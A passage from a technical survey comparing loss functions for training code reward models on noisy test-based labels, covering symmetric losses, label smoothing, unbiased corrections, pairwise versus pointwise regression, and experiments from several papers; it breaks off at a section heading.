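for a constant K. Reversing a label turns ℓ(z) into ℓ(−z), which equals K − ℓ(z). If R is the average loss on clean pairs, the average with a share e reversed is therefore

(1 − e)R + e(K − R) = (1 − 2e)R + eK

When the reversal rate e is below one half, the noisy loss is an increasing linear function of the clean loss, so the same model minimises both, however limited the model is. Maheshwara and Manwani (2023), in *RoLNiP*, credit the condition for binary classification to a 2015 paper by Ghosh and colleagues. The condition doesn't require knowing e.

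The sums below show which losses meet the condition.

| Loss | Formula | Sum at z = 0 | Sum at z = 1.5 | Sum at z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 1.39 | 1.90 | 5.01 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^z) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Haddad lists hinge loss as symmetric, but the sum is constant only for gaps between −1 and 1.

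In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply symmetric losses to reward models trained on noisy preferences. They prove that, with enough data, a sufficiently flexible reward model trained with a standard symmetric loss ranks answers correctly. They also prove that a correct ranking is enough for reinforcement learning to improve the policy over its starting point, though the result may not be the best possible policy.

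A drawback of the sigmoid loss is that score gaps no longer reflect the strength of a preference. For a pair with true preference p and score gap z, the expected loss is p − (2p − 1)σ(z). This falls as the gap widens for any p above one half, so training pushes the gap towards infinity whether p is 0.55 or 0.99. This hardly matters for picking the best of N programs, but it matters for reinforcement learning, which responds to the size of the reward.

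Sigmoid loss is also harder to optimise because it has almost no slope for a pair that the model orders wrongly with a wide gap, so training hardly corrects the mistake. At z = −5, the magnitude of the slope is about 0.007, compared with 0.99 for the logistic loss. The same flatness limits the influence of pairs with reversed labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) attributes part of the gain from such losses to their upper bound. Unhinged loss is convex and has a constant slope, but it falls without limit as the gap grows, so the model's weights need a constraint.

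Haddad got mixed results from training linear ranking models on four datasets with up to 49 per cent of labels flipped. The sigmoid version of the pairwise loss tended to do best at high noise, while ordinary losses were competitive at low noise. The sigmoid version of the pointwise loss did badly on two datasets at every noise level, even with no labels flipped, so noise can't have been the cause.

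Nishimori and colleagues trained networks to judge which of two handwritten digits is larger. Reversing the labels on 40 per cent of pairs lowered accuracy from 91.2 to 68.8 per cent with sigmoid loss and from 89.8 to 58.3 per cent with logistic loss. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model directly on preference pairs. On one dataset of general assistant answers with 40 per cent of pairs reversed, the win rate was 5.2 points higher with sigmoid loss than with logistic loss. It was already 3.0 points higher without added reversals, so more than half of the advantage came from something other than resistance to the added noise.

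All of these guarantees assume that the reversal rate doesn't depend on the programs. Nishimori and colleagues extend theirs to judges that make more mistakes when the better answer is in one position, which is reasonable if the order of presentation is random. They also give the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, but in that case the error depends on which model wrote the answer, as in CodePMP. They acknowledge that real errors often depend on the answers, and that similar answers are easier to confuse.

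### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

Developers can also keep the logistic loss and adjust it for an assumed reversal rate e. The simpler adjustment is *label smoothing*, which treats each label as partly wrong:

(1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z)

For a single pair, the smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of log((1 − e)/e), or 2.20 with e = 0.1. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so smoothing weakens the pressure on a network to memorise a reversed pair with an extreme gap.

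Smoothing doesn't undo the reversals, because its expected effect is the same as reversing another share e of the labels at random. If 10 per cent of pairs are already reversed and the developer smooths with e = 0.1, the model trains as if 18 per cent were reversed, and the widest possible gap drops from 2.20 to 1.52. Smoothing weakens the average signal, so any benefit has to come from less memorisation.

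Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, instead subtract the expected effect of the reversals:

[(1 − e)ℓ(z) − eℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2e)

A pair has the right label with probability 1 − e and contributes [(1 − e)ℓ(z) − eℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2e) to the corrected loss. With probability e its label is reversed, and it contributes the same expression with z and −z exchanged. In the average, the ℓ(−z) terms cancel and the coefficient of ℓ(z) is [(1 − e)² − e²] / (1 − 2e) = 1. The expected loss equals the clean loss, so the correction is *unbiased*. It was developed for training a policy directly on preference pairs and has also been shown to work for reward models. For a symmetric loss, the correction only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so it doesn't change which model is best.

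By their estimate, the correction needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs to reach the same quality as with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at 10 per cent reversals and 25 times as many at 40 per cent.

A more serious drawback appears when the logistic formula is written out. Since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the corrected loss simplifies to

ℓ(z) − e·z / (1 − 2e)

The second term falls without limit as the gap grows. With e = 0.1, the loss is −0.62 at a gap of 5 and −6.25 at a gap of 50. Reversed pairs counteract this on average, because widening the gap in the right direction raises their loss. But a network that memorises each pair can widen every gap in the direction of its label, even for reversed pairs, and so lower the training loss indefinitely. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantees assume bounded scores, which rules this out.

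If a developer sets e, the assumed rate of reversed pairs, to 0.1 when only 2.7 per cent are reversed, the expected loss for a pair with a clear winner has no lower limit, even with unlimited data. In practice the true rate is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing e by cross-validation, trying several values and comparing results on held-out data.

In one test on film reviews, researchers reversed 40 per cent of the preference pairs, trained reward models on the data, and used those models to train policies to write positive reviews. The average true reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with a loss corrected for the reversal rate, compared with 0.99 with clean labels. Nishimori and colleagues found no such benefit from smoothing or correction when they trained policies directly on pairs of assistant answers, even though they gave the correction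 the true reversal rate. With 40 per cent of pairs reversed, win rates on one dataset were 55.5 per cent for the ordinary loss, 54.4 per cent for smoothing and 55.2 per cent for the correction.

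## Errors shared by all programs for one problem

Suppose a problem has 20 tests, and 6 of them have wrong expected outputs that no program returns. A correct program passes the other 14, so its pass rate is 0.70. A flawed program that passes 8 of those 14 has a pass rate of 0.40. If a program must pass every test to count as correct, every program for the problem gets the label "wrong", including the correct one. Comparing the two pass rates still ranks the correct program higher.

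The pair rule determines whether that comparison reaches the reward model. AceCoder's rule requires a pass rate above 0.8 for the preferred program and a gap above 0.4, so it drops this pair. The wrong tests remove some training data but don't produce a wrong label. With 20 tests, four such errors are enough to prevent a correct program from being preferred. A strict rule that requires the preferred program to pass every test gives no pairs here either. A developer could instead divide each pass rate by the best one for the problem, which turns 0.70 and 0.40 into 1.00 and 0.57. But on a problem that no program solves, this would raise the best incorrect program's score to 1.00 if it passes any tests.

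### Shifted and shrunken gaps

The correct program always gives the right output, so the six wrong tests lower both pass rates equally only if the flawed program also gives the right output on those tests' inputs. The table shows what the flawed program would score with the six tests corrected.

| Affected inputs the flawed program gets right | Its true pass rate | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
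| 6 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The wrong tests shift both programs' scores equally only in the top row. In the other rows, they also shrink the gap between the scores, because the correct program loses credit on tests that the flawed one would have failed anyway. If 30 per cent of the tests are wrong and they fall on random inputs, every gap shrinks by 30 per cent on average.

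A completely correct program can't fall behind a flawed one in this way, since it passes every sound test and no program passes the affected ones. But the errors can reverse the ranking of two flawed programs. Suppose one program is right on 12 of the 14 sound tests and none of the six affected inputs, while another is right on 10 of the sound tests and all six affected inputs. Their true pass rates are 0.60 and 0.80, but their measured rates are 0.60 and 0.50.

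### Fitting rewards or fitting differences

Lee and colleagues analyse the case of a pure shift. They write the reward for a program as

r(problem, program) = f(problem, program) + b(problem)

The reward model has to learn f, but it need not be able to represent b, which can be any function of the problem. Because b changes the rewards of all programs for a problem by the same amount, it doesn't affect which program is best.

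They compare two ways to fit a scalar reward model. *Value regression* is pointwise and minimises the average of

[score − r]²

*Value difference regression* is pairwise and minimises, over pairs of programs for the same problem, the average of

[(score₁ − score₂) − (r₁ − r₂)]²

The problem term b cancels out of the pairwise target, because r₁ − r₂ = (f₁ + b) − (f₂ + b) = f₁ − f₂. In the opening example, value regression fits the scores to 0.70 and 0.40, and value difference regression fits their difference to 0.30.

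This benefit comes from removing each problem's average error, which a developer can do without forming pairs. The pairwise loss is proportional to the squared error that remains after subtracting that average, and a developer can compute this remaining error in one pass through the data. Value regression with a separate free constant for every training problem would minimise the same quantity.

Lee and colleagues construct a case in which a term unrelated to the programs misleads value regression about them. The version below uses their numbers, with a maximum reward of 1, but the programs and problems are invented. One problem has sound tests and the other has mostly wrong ones. The recursive program is better by 0.125 on both, but the policy writes it more often for the badly tested problem.

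| | Recursive program | Program with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with sound tests | 0.875 (25% of samples) | 0.75 (75% of samples) |
| Reward with bad tests | 0.125 (75% of samples) | 0 (25% of samples) |
| Average reward over all samples | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The loop has the higher average because most of its samples come from the well-tested problem. Value regression chooses between two models. One scores the two kinds of program by these averages, and the other has the correct difference of 0.125 but doesn't account for the problem. The averages fit the rewards better, with a mean squared error of 0.11 against 0.28, so with enough data value regression almost certainly selects the loop. It then loses 0.125 per problem, however much data is added. Value difference regression finds the correct model as soon as the training data include both programs for a single problem. With two samples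 for each of ten problems drawn at random from these two, the chance that this never happens is below 1 per cent.

The failure occurs only if the problem term varies, the policy writes different kinds of program for different problems, and the model can't represent the problem term. The third condition is the least certain for a large network, which reads the problem statement and can learn that vague problems tend to get low pass rates. It can also memorise the level of each training problem. Lee and colleagues assume that the reward is a learnable part plus a problem term, but leave open whether this holds for language models.

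### The error bounds

Lee and colleagues also bound the errors of both methods when the learner chooses from a finite set of candidate models. The data contain n problems with m programs each, or nm programs in total. The bounds apply to the squared error of the scores after subtracting each problem's mean, so they cover errors in the score gaps between a problem's programs but not errors in the problem's overall score level. The terms, without numerical constants, are as follows.

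| Source of error | Value regression | Value difference regression |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards that no candidate can fit | 2ε | none |
| Variation between problems | F² / n | F² / n |
| Size of the rewards | F·R / n | F·R / (nm) |
| Random noise in single labels | σ² / (nm) | σ² / (nm) |

All terms except 2ε are multiplied by log(M/δ), where M is the number of candidates and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. More candidates make it more likely that a bad one fits the sample well by luck.

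ε is the lowest mean squared error that any candidate could reach on the rewards themselves. If the candidates can't represent the problem term, ε stays above zero however much data there is. Subtraction removes this term from the pairwise bound.

F is the largest absolute score that any candidate gives. F²/n is the same for both methods and shrinks only with more problems. The model learns little about graph problems from 100 more sampled programs for a sorting problem.

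R is the largest possible reward, including the problem term, and it can be much larger than F. Suppose the scores only need to cover differences of up to 0.1 in either direction, while pass rates run from 0 to 1. Then F² is 0.01 and F·R is 0.1. The F·R term dominates the bound for value regression, where only adding problems reduces it. In value difference regression, adding programs per problem also reduces this term, and with 16 programs it falls from 0.1/n to about 0.006/n.

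The label noise σ² covers random errors in individual rewards, such as a timeout on a busy machine. Both methods average this noise over all nm programs.

In the full theorem, the constant on the F·R term is about 21 for value difference regression and 4 for value regression, so value difference regression has the advantage on that term only with six or more programs per problem. Both results are upper bounds on the error, and a smaller bound doesn't prove that the actual error is smaller. The recursion example is stronger evidence of a difference in actual error, because value regression provably fails there.

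Small errors in the gaps don't guarantee good choices either. The reward lost by picking the highest-scoring program is at most 2√(C − 1) times the square root of the squared error. C is the average of 1/p over problems, where p is the probability that the policy writes the rarest program any candidate would choose. If p is 1 per cent, the factor is about 20. Most exact program texts are far rarer, so the bound is too loose to predict actual losses for real code.

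### When subtraction costs too much

Lee and colleagues find that for linear models, whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features, subtraction can add variance that outweighs the bias it removes, because it also discards information. Suppose a policy almost always uses recursion for tree problems and loops for list problems. Value regression can learn from the difference in reward between the two groups of problems, but value difference regression learns about recursion only from the few problems with both kinds of program.

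If one program in a hundred has a feature, only 2 per cent of pairs differ in it. In a one-feature example from the paper, this makes one of the variance terms in the pairwise bound 13 times as large as its pointwise counterpart. That term shrinks with the square of the total number of programs, so it matters mainly for small datasets. The pointwise term can also be the larger one, when a feature is rare across problems but has no effect on comparisons within them.

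A simulation shows both effects. Each problem is a random point in five dimensions and has eight possible answers in two groups of four. Apart from the problem term, the reward depends only on the group. The policy favours one group for each problem and picks from the other with a set probability. Both methods train on 200 problems with eight noisy answers each. The table gives the average reward lost by value regression minus that lost by value difference regression, so pairs do better where the number is positive. The size of the problem term is measured relative to the part of the reward that depends on the answer.

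| Chance of an answer from the other group | No problem term | Size 0.25 | Size 0.5 | Size 1 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
| 0.02 | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.081 | +0.249 |
| 0.20 | −0.000 | +0.002 | +0.009 | +0.034 | +0.125 |
| 0.50 | −0.000 | +0.000 | +0.000 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Without a problem term, value regression did better in every row. With a 2 per cent chance of an answer from the other group, value difference regression lost only 0.004 more than value regression, although less than 8 per cent of the variation in the useful part of the reward lies within problems. When the problem term was twice the size of the useful part, value regression lost 0.249 more than value difference regression. In this simulation, value difference regression is therefore the safer choice as long as the data contain at least a few relevant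 comparisons. Without any, it does no better than guessing between the two groups, which gives the loss of 0.839 in the top row.

A developer rarely knows the size of the problem term. Lee and colleagues mixed the two losses and chose the mixture by cross-validation, holding out whole problems and measuring pairwise loss. Where the policy sampled from both groups, the result was close to the better of the two methods. In the top row it did worse, because the comparisons missing from the training data were also missing from the validation data.

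### Tests on language models

To compare the methods on real text, Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts from seven sources, including the Python exercises of MBPP, and had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write 1,000 answers to each. Three existing reward models supplied the rewards. The researchers trained linear scorers on the network's internal representation of each answer, using 800 prompts, and used them to pick one of the 1,000 answers to each of the other 200. With 64 or more labelled answers per training prompt, value difference regression lost significantly less reward than value regression with all three reward models. With 512 answers, it lost 9.7, 13.0 and 24.0 per cent less.

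AceCoder samples 16 programs per question, well below the 64 at which the advantage became consistent. The experiment also used reward-model scores instead of test results, and it doesn't explain the improvement. A linear scorer on a frozen network is probably worse at representing differences between prompts than a fully trained reward model, which could make subtraction look more useful than it would be in practice.

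Another experiment used competition mathematics. The labels were estimates of how often each reasoning step leads to a correct answer, and the trained scorers guided a search for solutions with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. With a linear scorer, the search solved 16 of 100 test problems after pairwise training and 15 after pointwise training. With a small neural network, it solved 13 and 10. Each result comes from a single search run, so differences of one and three problems could easily be due to chance.

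### From squared loss to Bradley-Terry loss

The bounds are for squared loss, and Lee and colleagues leave the Bradley-Terry loss as an open question. Their mathematics experiment used it for the pairwise scorers, but without supporting theory. The cancellation still holds with this loss, because adding a constant to both pass rates doesn't change which is higher and so leaves the preference label the same. The variance and sample-size results apply to Bradley-Terry training only by analogy.

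In one way, wrong tests affect the Bradley-Terry loss less than value difference regression. If wrong tests shrink the gap between two programs from 0.60 to 0.30, value difference regression learns 0.30. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the order of the two programs, so the shrinking doesn't affect it as long as the better program still scores higher.

AceCoder's pair rule partly undoes the cancellation. An error that shifts every program's pass rate equally doesn't change the gap between two programs, but it can move a program above or below the required minimum pass rate of 0.8. A shared error can therefore affect which problems enter the training set, even if it can't reverse their labels. Lee and colleagues do not analyse how pairs are selected.

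### Programs that share the test writer's misreading

Pairing fails if a program returns the same wrong outputs that the tests expect. Suppose a task asks for words sorted by length, with ties kept in their original order. The model that writes the tests sorts ties alphabetically instead, which changes the expected output for 6 of its 20 inputs. The correct program scores 0.70 again. A program with the same misreading passes those 6 tests, and if another bug makes it fail 2 of the remaining 14, it scores 0.90.

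A rule that only compares pass rates would now produce a reversed pair. AceCoder's rule drops the pair because the gap is 0.20. To be preferred to a completely correct program under that rule, a wrong program needs a lead of at least 9 tests out of 20, and it can gain that lead only on wrong tests. The reversal therefore survives only if at least 9 of the 20 tests are wrong. With exactly nine, the correct program scores 0.55 and the other has to pass all 20. With five tests, the minimum AceCoder allows, three wrong ones are enough. (The earlier count of four wrong tests out of 16 was lower because it allowed both programs to be flawed.)

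A misreading makes the expected output wrong on every input where the two readings differ, so the errors aren't independent. If each test had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, 9 or more errors in 20 would occur about 6 times in 100,000. In the sorting example, however, the number of errors depends on how often the test writer includes words of equal length, and 9 out of 20 would not be surprising. If the readings differ on all 20 inputs, the correct program passes no tests, so AceCoder's rule excludes it.

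AceCoder's test filter offers little protection against a misreading of the problem that many programs share. Zeng and colleagues keep only the tests that their proxy solution passes. This removes wrong expected outputs that no program returns, which do little harm to comparisons, but it may leave wrong outputs that rank an incorrect program above a correct one. Majority voting, which *Confidence-Gated Transductive Test Generation for Code Reranking* (2026) lists among the main ways to obtain expected outputs, has the same weakness.

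A misreading can reverse AceCoder's labels only if the test writer, the proxy solution and some of the sampled programs all share it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that this is more likely than it sounds. When two models both answer a question wrongly, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if the models are more accurate or have shared characteristics. AceCoder's proxy solutions and sampled programs both come from Qwen2.5-Coder models, so they may well share misreadings. The test writer, GPT-4o-mini, comes from another company, but the paper found high agreement even between some models with no known connection. However, it measured agreement between answers to questions, not between programs and tests.

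In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect on tests directly. They had five language models write ten programs for each task in three Python benchmarks. For each task, they kept the faulty program that failed the fewest reference tests, provided it failed no more than half of them. Tests that language models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14 per cent of the faults, compared with 25 per cent for tests written before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

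Separating the tests from the code therefore helps, but it still left three quarters of these faults undetected. Some misses may come from a shared misreading and others from tests that lack the right input. Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that are hard to find, so the detection rate for ordinary bugs should be higher. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* more directly counts misguided tests, which accept the bug. They made up only 0.46 per cent of the tests when models were given the repaired program, and substantially more when models were given the buggy one. Hiding faulty code from the test writer is an easy precaution, but it can't prevent two models from misreading the same sentence in the problem statement.

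### Biases tied to features of a program

Subtracting one program's rating from another's removes only the errors the two ratings share. Suppose a model judge adds 0.3 to every rating for one problem, and a further 0.5 to any program with comments. A correct program without comments should get 4.0 but gets 4.3. A worse program with comments should get 3.7 but gets 4.5. The 0.3 cancels, but the bonus for comments doesn't, so the measured difference is −0.2 instead of +0.3. Value regression would learn the same bonus, so neither method has an advantage in this case. Lee and colleagues note that errors that depend on the program generally remain after subtraction.

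A bonus for comments would cancel if both programs in a pair had comments or neither did, so the choice of pairs determines which biases affect the reward model. In AceCoder, one model writes all the programs for a question, so a preference for that model's style affects both programs in a pair equally. In CodePMP, a larger model writes one program and a smaller model writes the other, so the effect of any difference in their styles remains after the scores are subtracted.

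## Experiments comparing pairwise and pointwise training

To show that one loss tolerates label errors better than another, an experiment must vary the errors. Most comparisons train on one set of labels and report which model scores higher, so they measure average accuracy. Only one of the four experiments below deliberately adds errors, and it is not specific to code and does not test a pointwise loss.

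### Squared error and Bradley-Terry loss on the same programs

*MARTI-MARS²* describes several coding models that search for a solution together. Often more than one candidate passes the problem's public tests, and a reward model then picks the one most likely to pass the private tests.

To train this reward model, the researchers had several policies each write eight programs per problem in DeepCoder, a collection of coding problems. They ran the programs on the private tests and labelled each one 1 if it passed them all and 0 if not. They then trained two versions, both starting from the same general-purpose reward model. One version learned these labels with squared error, and the other learned with the Bradley-Terry loss from pairs of programs, mostly a passing and a failing program for the same problem.

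The researchers tested the models on two sets of programs for 175 LiveCodeBench problems, one from the policies before reinforcement learning and the other from the policies after it. About half the programs in each set were correct. To measure accuracy, the researchers treated a score above the median as a prediction that the program was correct.

| Reward model | AUC, first set | Accuracy, first set | AUC, second set | Accuracy, second set |
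|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 71.2 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry loss | 67.4 | 62.1 | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| Squared error | 78.7 | 69.9 | 79.3 | 71.6 |

Training with squared error improved the model on every measure, while training with the Bradley-Terry loss left it worse than before training. The paper also reports Spearman rank correlations, but these add nothing to the AUCs, because when half the programs are correct, the correlation is almost exactly √3 × (AUC − 0.5). For an AUC of 0.787, this formula gives the reported value of 0.497, and it matches the other five correlations to within 0.002.

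The main method uses squared error to train the model to predict the probability that a program passes the private tests. The researchers chose this target because they wanted a finer signal than pass or fail on the public tests. They don't explain why the Bradley-Terry version did so badly.

Part of the reason may be how they measured it. The definitions suggest that they pooled the programs for all problems before computing AUC, though they don't say so explicitly. With 175 problems and the same number of programs for each, at most one in 175 comparisons between a correct and a wrong program involves the same problem. The rest compare programs for different problems, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine the relative level of scores across problems. Setting the threshold at the median corrects for a constant added to every score, but not for one that differs between problems.

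A model can also raise its pooled AUC by recognising easy problems. Suppose 80 per cent of the programs are correct on half the problems and 20 per cent on the other half. A model that scores every program 1 on the easy problems and 0 on the hard ones has a pooled AUC of 0.80, slightly above the best result in the table. Yet it can't choose between two programs for the same problem, which is all the search uses it for.

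If the researchers did pool, the drop below the starting model is less surprising. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the scores of pairwise-trained models can carry information across prompts even though the loss doesn't require it, and further training on pairs could erase some of that information. But the Bradley-Terry version may also have become worse at ranking programs within a problem. A learning rate that suits squared error may not suit the Bradley-Terry loss, and the pairs leave out every problem on which all programs passed or all failed. Computing AUC separately for each problem would show how much of the gap matters for selection.

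Of the four, this is the most direct comparison on code, but it tests only average accuracy. The researchers did not vary the labels, so the result doesn't show how false passes or false fails affect training with either loss.

### Preferences and numerical scores for reasoning about code

In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to judge the reasoning that a policy writes before its program. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and a deliberately damaged one, with flaws such as a factual error or a missing step. This gave three kinds of preference pair: improved over damaged, improved over original, and original over damaged. They trained the reward model on all three with the Bradley-Terry loss.

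In this study, the "score-based" model is a smaller model that the researchers trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a model judge's ratings, not on test results. The judge, the same 32-billion-parameter model, rated the original reasoning for accuracy, rigour and coherence.

The researchers compared the two approaches on 219 pairs of sound and flawed reasoning about LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-4o and two of the researchers had checked the pairs. They also used the code and mathematics parts of RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs that tests whether a model prefers the correct final answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

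| Model | Reasoning about code | RewardBench, code | RewardBench, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 50.3 | 52.8 | 60.0 |
| 3B, trained on ratings | 51.0 | 49.4 | 47.2 |
| 3B, trained on preferences | 57.9 | 63.6 | 93.5 |
| 7B, before training | 53.8 | 43.9 | 65.8 |
| 7B, trained on ratings | 57.7 | 80.2 | 71.8 |
| 7B, trained on preferences | 62.6 | 88.6 | 99.8 |

Pairwise training did better than pointwise training in every column. The leads on mathematics are much too large to be due to chance, but the 7-billion-parameter model's lead on reasoning about code is 11 of 219 pairs, which could easily be chance.

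Fan and colleagues suggest that language models handle fine numerical differences poorly, so a single number can't express a subtle difference in quality. Another possible explanation is the difference in training data. The preference-trained model was trained on damaged reasoning paired with sound reasoning, while the score-based model was trained only on the originals. The same model wrote and rated those originals, so the ratings may have been uniformly high and provided little training signal. A fairer test would train a scalar model with squared error on the judge's ratings of all three versions.

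Changing the data while keeping the loss also had a large effect. When a second language model wrote half of the preference data, the 7-billion-parameter model's average over the three columns fell by 8.3 points, from 83.7 to 75.4, compared with a gap of 13.8 points between preferences and ratings. *ReCode* therefore tests how the training data is produced more than it tests the choice of loss. Like *MARTI-MARS²*, it measures average accuracy.

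### False positives on steps of mathematical reasoning

Outside code, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* comes closer to isolating the effect of the loss. It studies models that judge single steps in a mathematical solution. In PRM800K, a common training set for such models, 73.1 per cent of steps are correct, and the researchers argue that pointwise training on such unbalanced data makes a model accept too many wrong steps. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, accepted 69.3 per cent of the wrong steps in the PRMBench benchmark. These *false positives* are errors by the reward model, unlike false passes, which are errors in the labels.

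The researchers fine-tuned this model on the same correct and incorrect steps, once with a pointwise loss (cross-entropy) and once with a pairwise loss. The false-positive rate fell to 67.3 per cent with the pointwise loss and 61.8 per cent with the pairwise loss, a difference of 724 false positives on roughly 13,100 incorrect steps.

In one example, a correct step scores 0.85 and a nearly correct one scores 0.80. Cross-entropy gives the second score a large loss (1.61) and pushes it towards zero. Since the two steps share most of their reasoning, this can also lower the correct step's score. The pairwise loss depends only on the gap of 0.05 and widens it, without requiring either score to reach a particular value.

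That freedom makes a false-positive rate hard to interpret. If all of a model's scores shift down, it accepts fewer wrong steps at a fixed threshold but also rejects more correct ones, and its ranking is no better. A second set of results includes both kinds of error.

| Training | Wrong steps accepted (%) | Correct steps rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.3 | 4.3 |
| Pointwise loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0 | 6.0 |
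| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1 | 7.1 |
| PRISM: pairwise loss, 132,000 pairs, easiest first | 47.1 | 12.7 |

In every row where the model accepts fewer wrong steps, it also rejects more correct ones. PRISM, the full method, had a better trade-off than the starting model when tested across a range of thresholds, so its gain doesn't come only from stricter scoring. However, this test doesn't compare the pairwise and pointwise losses.

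The paper also contains a proof that pairwise training gives fewer false positives at any given rate of accepting correct steps. The proof assumes that, relative to cross-entropy, pairwise training raises the scores of all correct steps and lowers those of all wrong ones by the same amount. That is most of what the proof is meant to establish. The researchers support this assumption with a plot of the scores of wrong steps, which doesn't show the scores of correct ones.

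They care most about false positives because drawing more samples can't remove them. Suppose a reward model only accepts or rejects answers, and best-of-N picks at random from those it accepts. If half of all answers are correct and the model accepts every correct one, the chance of picking a correct answer approaches 1 / (1 + α) as N grows, where α is the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rates from the comparison on identical steps also held for whole answers, this limit would be 0.60 for pointwise training and 0.62 for pairwise.

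None of these experiments adds label errors, so they too concern average accuracy. They suggest that unbalanced fine-tuning data can't fully explain the false positives, because pointwise training on the matched data, which contained a wrong step for every correct one, still left the false-positive rate at 67.3 per cent. However, the starting model had already learned from other data, and this fine-tuning may have been too short to undo the effects of that earlier training.

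### Flipping preference labels at random

Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, added errors to preference data from general assistant tasks by reversing a random share of the labels. They then retrained two kinds of reward model and tested both on RewardBench. One was a scalar model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Its best score during training declined steadily with 10 to 20 per cent of the labels reversed, and fell to chance with 50 per cent. They show these results in charts but give no numbers in the text.

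The result at 50 per cent is unavoidable for a model that relies on the labels alone, since labels reversed at that rate contain no information about quality. At lower reversal rates, a flexible Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data would still rank answers correctly, so the decline there results from the finite training set, for example because the network memorises reversed pairs.

The other model, PaTaRM, writes criteria for each answer and then scores it. It sees one answer at a time, but its training depends on pairs. During training, it judges each answer several times. A judgment of the preferred answer earns a reward if its score is above the rejected answer's average, and a judgment of the rejected answer earns a reward if its score is below the preferred answer's average. The experiment therefore compares two ways of learning from pairs, and neither model uses a pointwise loss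 on separately labelled answers.

PaTaRM's best score was higher with 10 to 20 per cent of the labels reversed than with none. Jian and colleagues think mild noise breaks up superficial patterns that the model would otherwise exploit. With half the labels reversed, its score dropped and then partly recovered.

This recovery can't have come from information in the reversed labels. Jian and colleagues attribute it partly to averaging over several judgments, which preserves what the model had learned in an earlier round of fine-tuning. The underlying language model, Qwen3-8B, also scores 78.1 on RewardBench without any of this training, so PaTaRM started with some ability to judge answers, while the scalar model's output layer was new and untrained. Starting ability isn't enough on its own, however, because another generative model that compares answers in pairs also collapsed at 50 per cent.

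With clean labels, the scalar model scored slightly higher on RewardBench, at 86.3 against 84.3. The flipped-label test therefore measures noise tolerance, but it is not evidence for choosing either pairwise or pointwise losses over the other.

### The loss and the choice of training data

Building pairs changes the training data as well as the loss, because it drops programs that pointwise training would usually keep.

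Discarding examples can reduce label errors regardless of the training loss. In an invented example, a policy writes 200 programs, and the developer labels a program as passing if its pass rate is above 0.8.

| Measured pass rate | Correct programs | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 85 | 12 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 12 | 38 |
| Below 0.4 | 3 | 50 |

Of the 200 programs, 27 (13.5 per cent) have wrong labels. Dropping the middle row leaves 150 programs, of which 15 (10 per cent) have wrong labels. If the developer pairs every passing program with every failing one, dropping the middle row also lowers the share of reversed pairs from 2.3 to 0.8 per cent, excluding pairs of equally good programs. If an experiment trained a pointwise model on all 200 programs and a pairwise model on only the top and bottom rows, some of the improvement attributed to the loss would come from the cleaner labels.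 Dropping the middle row also has a drawback, because it removes 38 wrong programs that pass many tests, and a reward model needs to recognise such programs.

*ReCode* shows how much the choice of pairs can matter when the loss stays the same. Of its three kinds of pair, the one that matched an improved version against a damaged one had the widest difference in quality. Used alone, it gave the best model, beating the other two by an average of 22.2 per cent. Using all three kinds was better still, so narrower pairs add something to the wide ones. AceCoder's test filter also improved selection without changing the loss.

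PRISM's filter may remove label errors more directly. The researchers discarded pairs that the starting model ranked in the opposite order to their labels, because they considered these too hard to learn from. This filter and a minimum margin of 0.1 left about 12,000 of the original 26,000 pairs. A reasonably good starting model will rank many pairs with reversed labels correctly, so the filter probably removes these along with difficult pairs. It could do the same for pointwise training.

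Pairing also balances passing and failing programs. Three passing and five failing programs make fifteen pairs, so each class appears fifteen times, while pointwise training uses three passing programs and five failing ones. A developer can get the same balance in pointwise training by weighting the programs.

Pairwise training can seem to tolerate noise when it has only discarded the problems affected by shared errors. Suppose one wrong expected output causes all eight programs for a problem to fail. A strict pairing rule forms no pairs from them, so a pairwise model never trains on the error. A pointwise model trains on eight "wrong" labels, some of them on correct programs. A developer could prevent this by dropping every problem that no program solves, but this would also remove some genuine failures. Discarding problems differs from the cancellation that Lee and colleagues analyse, in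 which the programs stay in the data.

### A test that would separate the two

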